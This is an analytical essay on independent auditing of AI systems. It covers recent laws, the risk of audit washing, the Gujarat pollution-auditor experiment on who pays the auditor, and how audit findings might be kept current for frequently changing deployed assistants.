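Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals were not, it said, about safety concerns or speaking out.

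All three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that what the company said about their dismissal might have discouraged others from openly disagreeing about safety. The Associated Press reported both sides, and there is not enough public information to determine which is right.

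The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to. An employee can be responsible for briefing an evaluator and still break a rule about what to send or how to send it. A company could also enforce a vague confidentiality rule mainly against people whose messages embarrass it. To judge the case, an outsider would need the rule as it stood at the time, the messages, and evidence of how OpenAI treated similar conduct by other staff.

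Brundage and colleagues recommend clear agreements on what auditors may examine and how they may use it, quick independent mediation of disputes, and protected channels for whistleblowers. An agreement could also list what employees may tell an evaluator without asking first. Anthropic encouraged employees to treat METR's team like colleagues, which is a step in this direction, but a written rule would protect employees better. Without one, the most useful witnesses have good reason to keep quiet, and the evaluator can't tell how much she has missed.

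### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards. Developers must also summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. The law does not require them to hire an auditor, so a truthful statement that no outside evaluators were involved would seem to satisfy the summary requirement.

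The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models goes further. Companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with duties in the AI Act that began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. Signatories that develop the riskiest models commit to having independent outsiders evaluate those models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often.

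Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that these rules cover. The EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, a stronger demand than disclosure or a commitment with exceptions. California's SB 813 addresses the supply of auditors through independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 does so through a registry. A yearly audit can still be shallow. Its report may be based on a few weeks of black-box testing or several months with internal records, so a buyer should check the auditor's access and the assurance level before reading the conclusion.

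SB 53 and the EU code cover developers' guardrails that reduce severe risks, such as a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. They also cover some access privileges, because both require developers to protect model weights and therefore to limit which people and systems can access them. Neither requires anyone to list the credentials held by an ordinary customer's system. The developer of the shop's model could comply fully with both even if the shop's refund assistant held a token that gave it access to the whole mailbox.

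## Whether audits make deployed AI safer

People who call for AI audits usually expect them to prevent harm. That expectation rests on five premises:

1. Users cannot check a company's safety claims themselves.
2. A qualified outsider with enough access can.
3. The audit's criteria track real risks.
4. The auditor reports truthfully.
5. The findings change what companies do.

If any one of these premises is false, even a thorough audit may not make anyone safer. Evidence from AI supports the first two premises for some claims. The record on the third is poor so far. Most of the support for the fourth, and much of it for the fifth, comes from an experiment with factories in India.

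### What outsiders can check and users can't

Fortune (2026) argued in August that the public sees only what AI companies choose to disclose, and that the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing a test. Publishing more would be cheaper than hiring auditors, but Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. A shopper who asked for the refund assistant's full log would be asking for other people's emails, and few shoppers could tell from a token's scopes whether the assistant can read too much. A large buyer such as a bank can send an agent thousands of test messages before signing a contract, but those tests don't reveal which of the supplier's employees can loosen the agent's filters.

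Outsiders with access have found things that others missed, as New York State's auditors did when they re-examined employers that the city had already reviewed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a more routine procedure, in which outside assessors establish who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview those people, and grade both how the work was done and its results. Early tests of the procedure found problems specific to each system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, also accepts that assessors with their own methods can offer a fresh view of whether a developer's safety conclusions are sound.

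The main doubt about audits is whether anyone knows how to measure what matters for safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, favours outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and finds little agreement on the key risks. When the US telecommunications agency NTIA invited public comments, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits are possible before people agree on criteria.

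This doubt, like Cotra's about audits of frontier developers, applies strongly to claims about a model's hidden aims but only weakly to the 200-euro limit. The second premise therefore holds only for some claims, and an audit report should list the claims the auditor could not test.

### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak audit to make a company look safer than it is. Some of the NTIA's commenters warned of this, and of audits becoming rote checklists or coming under the industry's control. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to audit standards can be "actively harmful". In its authors' view, internal audits easily become safety-washing, and standards written by the industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

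A weak audit can do harm if it leads companies to stop their own testing. In a hypothetical example, 20% of shops use a refund assistant with a serious fault, and the shops' own tests would find half of these faults. Without an audit, 10% of shops have a fault they don't know about. If an auditor who mainly reads policies finds only one fault in ten, and the shops stop testing because the clean reports reassure them, that share rises to 18%. An auditor who found eight faults in ten would lower it to 4%, even if the shops stopped testing.

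New York's bias audits, which can omit everything a hiring tool has access to, and the allegations against Delve show how a report can reassure people without good reason. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says that an evaluator may also have helped design the controls it reviews, or that major risks may fall outside the agreed scope, so that customers mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain if buyers became more demanding, but both problems are familiar from other kinds of auditing.

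Better criteria might solve much of this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the US. According to Desai, a new joint offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which adds quarterly technical tests of the agent to the usual review of controls.

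It is still unclear whether agents with such certificates have fewer incidents. An insurer could find out by comparing claims for certified and uncertified agents, although careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. Until someone does, the third premise rests largely on how plausible the criteria are.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system already had safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

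The plants still chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. Their study covered 473 plants around two cities for two years. They randomly selected about half the plants and changed four things:

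1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a few weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the two groups:

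| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new system. The improvement therefore came, at least in large part, from the terms of the work rather than from hiring more honest firms.

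Plants in the new group also polluted less, with emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audit visits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

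The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The most polluting plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator punished large violations more severely. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

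Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

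### How much of this carries over to AI

An AI company creates the same conflict of interest when it chooses and pays its assessor. Desai points out that September's White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangements will create meaningful oversight.

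Refusing money from the company solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator can also depend on it for access. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research agrees that this tension is worrying and says that, for Redwood, losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". The loss would be more serious for an organisation whose main work requires those relationships.

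The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund assessors, similar to Gujarat's central pool. Random assignment and re-checks would also matter, since accreditation alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

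The experiment transfers best to products like the refund assistant. An insurer could collect fees from the firms that build such assistants, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the audits. A hash of the configuration would confirm that both auditors tested the same system. If an auditor faked ten audits, the chance that at least one would be repeated is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

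The Gujarat approach transfers less well to frontier developers. Gujarat's re-checkers used standard instruments, but two experts may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its operators. Gujarat also had 34 to 42 audit firms taking part each year, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client. That would suit frontier AI, but it would also give auditors and developers time to become friendly.

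### Whether companies act on the findings

Honest audit reports changed behaviour in Gujarat mainly where the regulator punished what they revealed. Most AI audits have no regulator to punish what they find. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI work at Meta, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe.

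Some companies act on findings voluntarily, as when developers fixed problems that the British and American government institutes had found. These cases show that findings can change a product. They don't show how often companies ignore findings, because outsiders rarely learn about the ones that changed nothing. The White House accord calls for internal teams to address the risks that assessors identify, overseen by an independent committee of the company's own board.

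Customers and insurers could apply more pressure. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, particularly for health and defence, and settle whether insurance policies cover AI risks. The payment service could lower the shop assistant's daily cap from 5,000 euros to 500 until the shop fixes a serious fault. That would give the shop a reason to act within days, without any new law.

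### Yearly audits of systems that change weekly

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues for ongoing evaluation grounded in law instead of occasional tests. Frequent changes to a system strengthen the case for ongoing evaluation, because each change could make an audit's findings false. Suppose a shop changes its assistant once a week, and each change has a 2% chance of making an audited claim false. The chance that the claim is still true is 0.98¹³, or 77%, after a quarter and 0.98⁵², or 35%, after a year.

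An expiry rule for settings has to fit how often they change. The shop's disclosure record expires after any change, so with weekly changes it would be out of date almost all the time. A better rule would tie each claim to the settings it depends on. Switching to a new model would then end the claim that the assistant treats customers alike, but not the claim about the 200-euro limit. Adding a gift-card tool would end only the claim about the limit if the replies to customers stayed the same.

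Such a rule works only if the auditor learns of every change, including those made outside the shop's software. For instance, the email provider would have to report when a mailbox token is given wider access. Software could then rerun the relevant tests and alert a named person if one fails. The auditor should also control the public notice that a conclusion has expired, because the shop would have a reason to delay it.

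### The case against mandatory audits

The NTIA's commenters also questioned whether the law should require audits. One worry is cost. Desai, who wants stronger standards, warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. A basic frontier audit would cost a developer that California's law counts as large at most 0.12% of its yearly revenue, even at the top of Brundage and colleagues' price range. The same amount could ruin a small firm that builds refund assistants. A mandate could avoid this by matching the depth of the audit to the risk, and by letting one audit of the builder's standard product cover every shop that uses it, with a shorter check of each shop's own settings.

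In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue by analogy with financial auditing that mandatory audits under government oversight could hold companies to account without discouraging innovation.

Another objection is that giving auditors deep access creates a security risk. The European think tank interface replies that a secure setting can protect sensitive details, though this reduces the risk without removing it. For the shop the risk is small, because most tests need only a copy of the assistant that handles no real money.

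The shortage of auditors is a stronger objection. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. If thousands of companies suddenly had to buy audits, many would probably choose the cheapest. In Gujarat, where audits were mandatory, plants could buy one for less than the cost of taking the measurements it required. The think tank interface recommends grants and competitions to increase the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

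Legislators may also write rules too early. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that hasty rules could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. They favour California's approach of first requiring companies to disclose evidence that the government can verify. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) goes further and wants frontier models to pass mandatory safety vetting before release, as the US already requires for many products that affect health and safety.

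These objections count heavily against requiring every company to buy an audit next year, but much less against requiring audits only for the largest developers, with funding from a common pool and a scope limited at first to claims that auditors can already test.

### Testing an audit against CDT's warnings

CDT has set out eight conditions for effective outside assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Checking for these three failures is a useful first test of any audit.

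A SOC 2 report that covers employee accounts but not the assistant's mailbox token fails on the first point. CDT's example is New York's hiring law, whose scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. METR's study of Anthropic examined an important source of risk, but Anthropic's redactions left the public without some of the evidence it needed.

An audit of the refund assistant could easily fail on the second point. The approval limit, payment cap and email filter mostly protect the shop's money. They don't help a customer with a cracked kettle if the filter blocks their honest email or the assistant refuses their valid claim. To cover that harm, an auditor would have to send the assistant a few hundred valid claims, written the way real customers write, and count how many it fails to pay.
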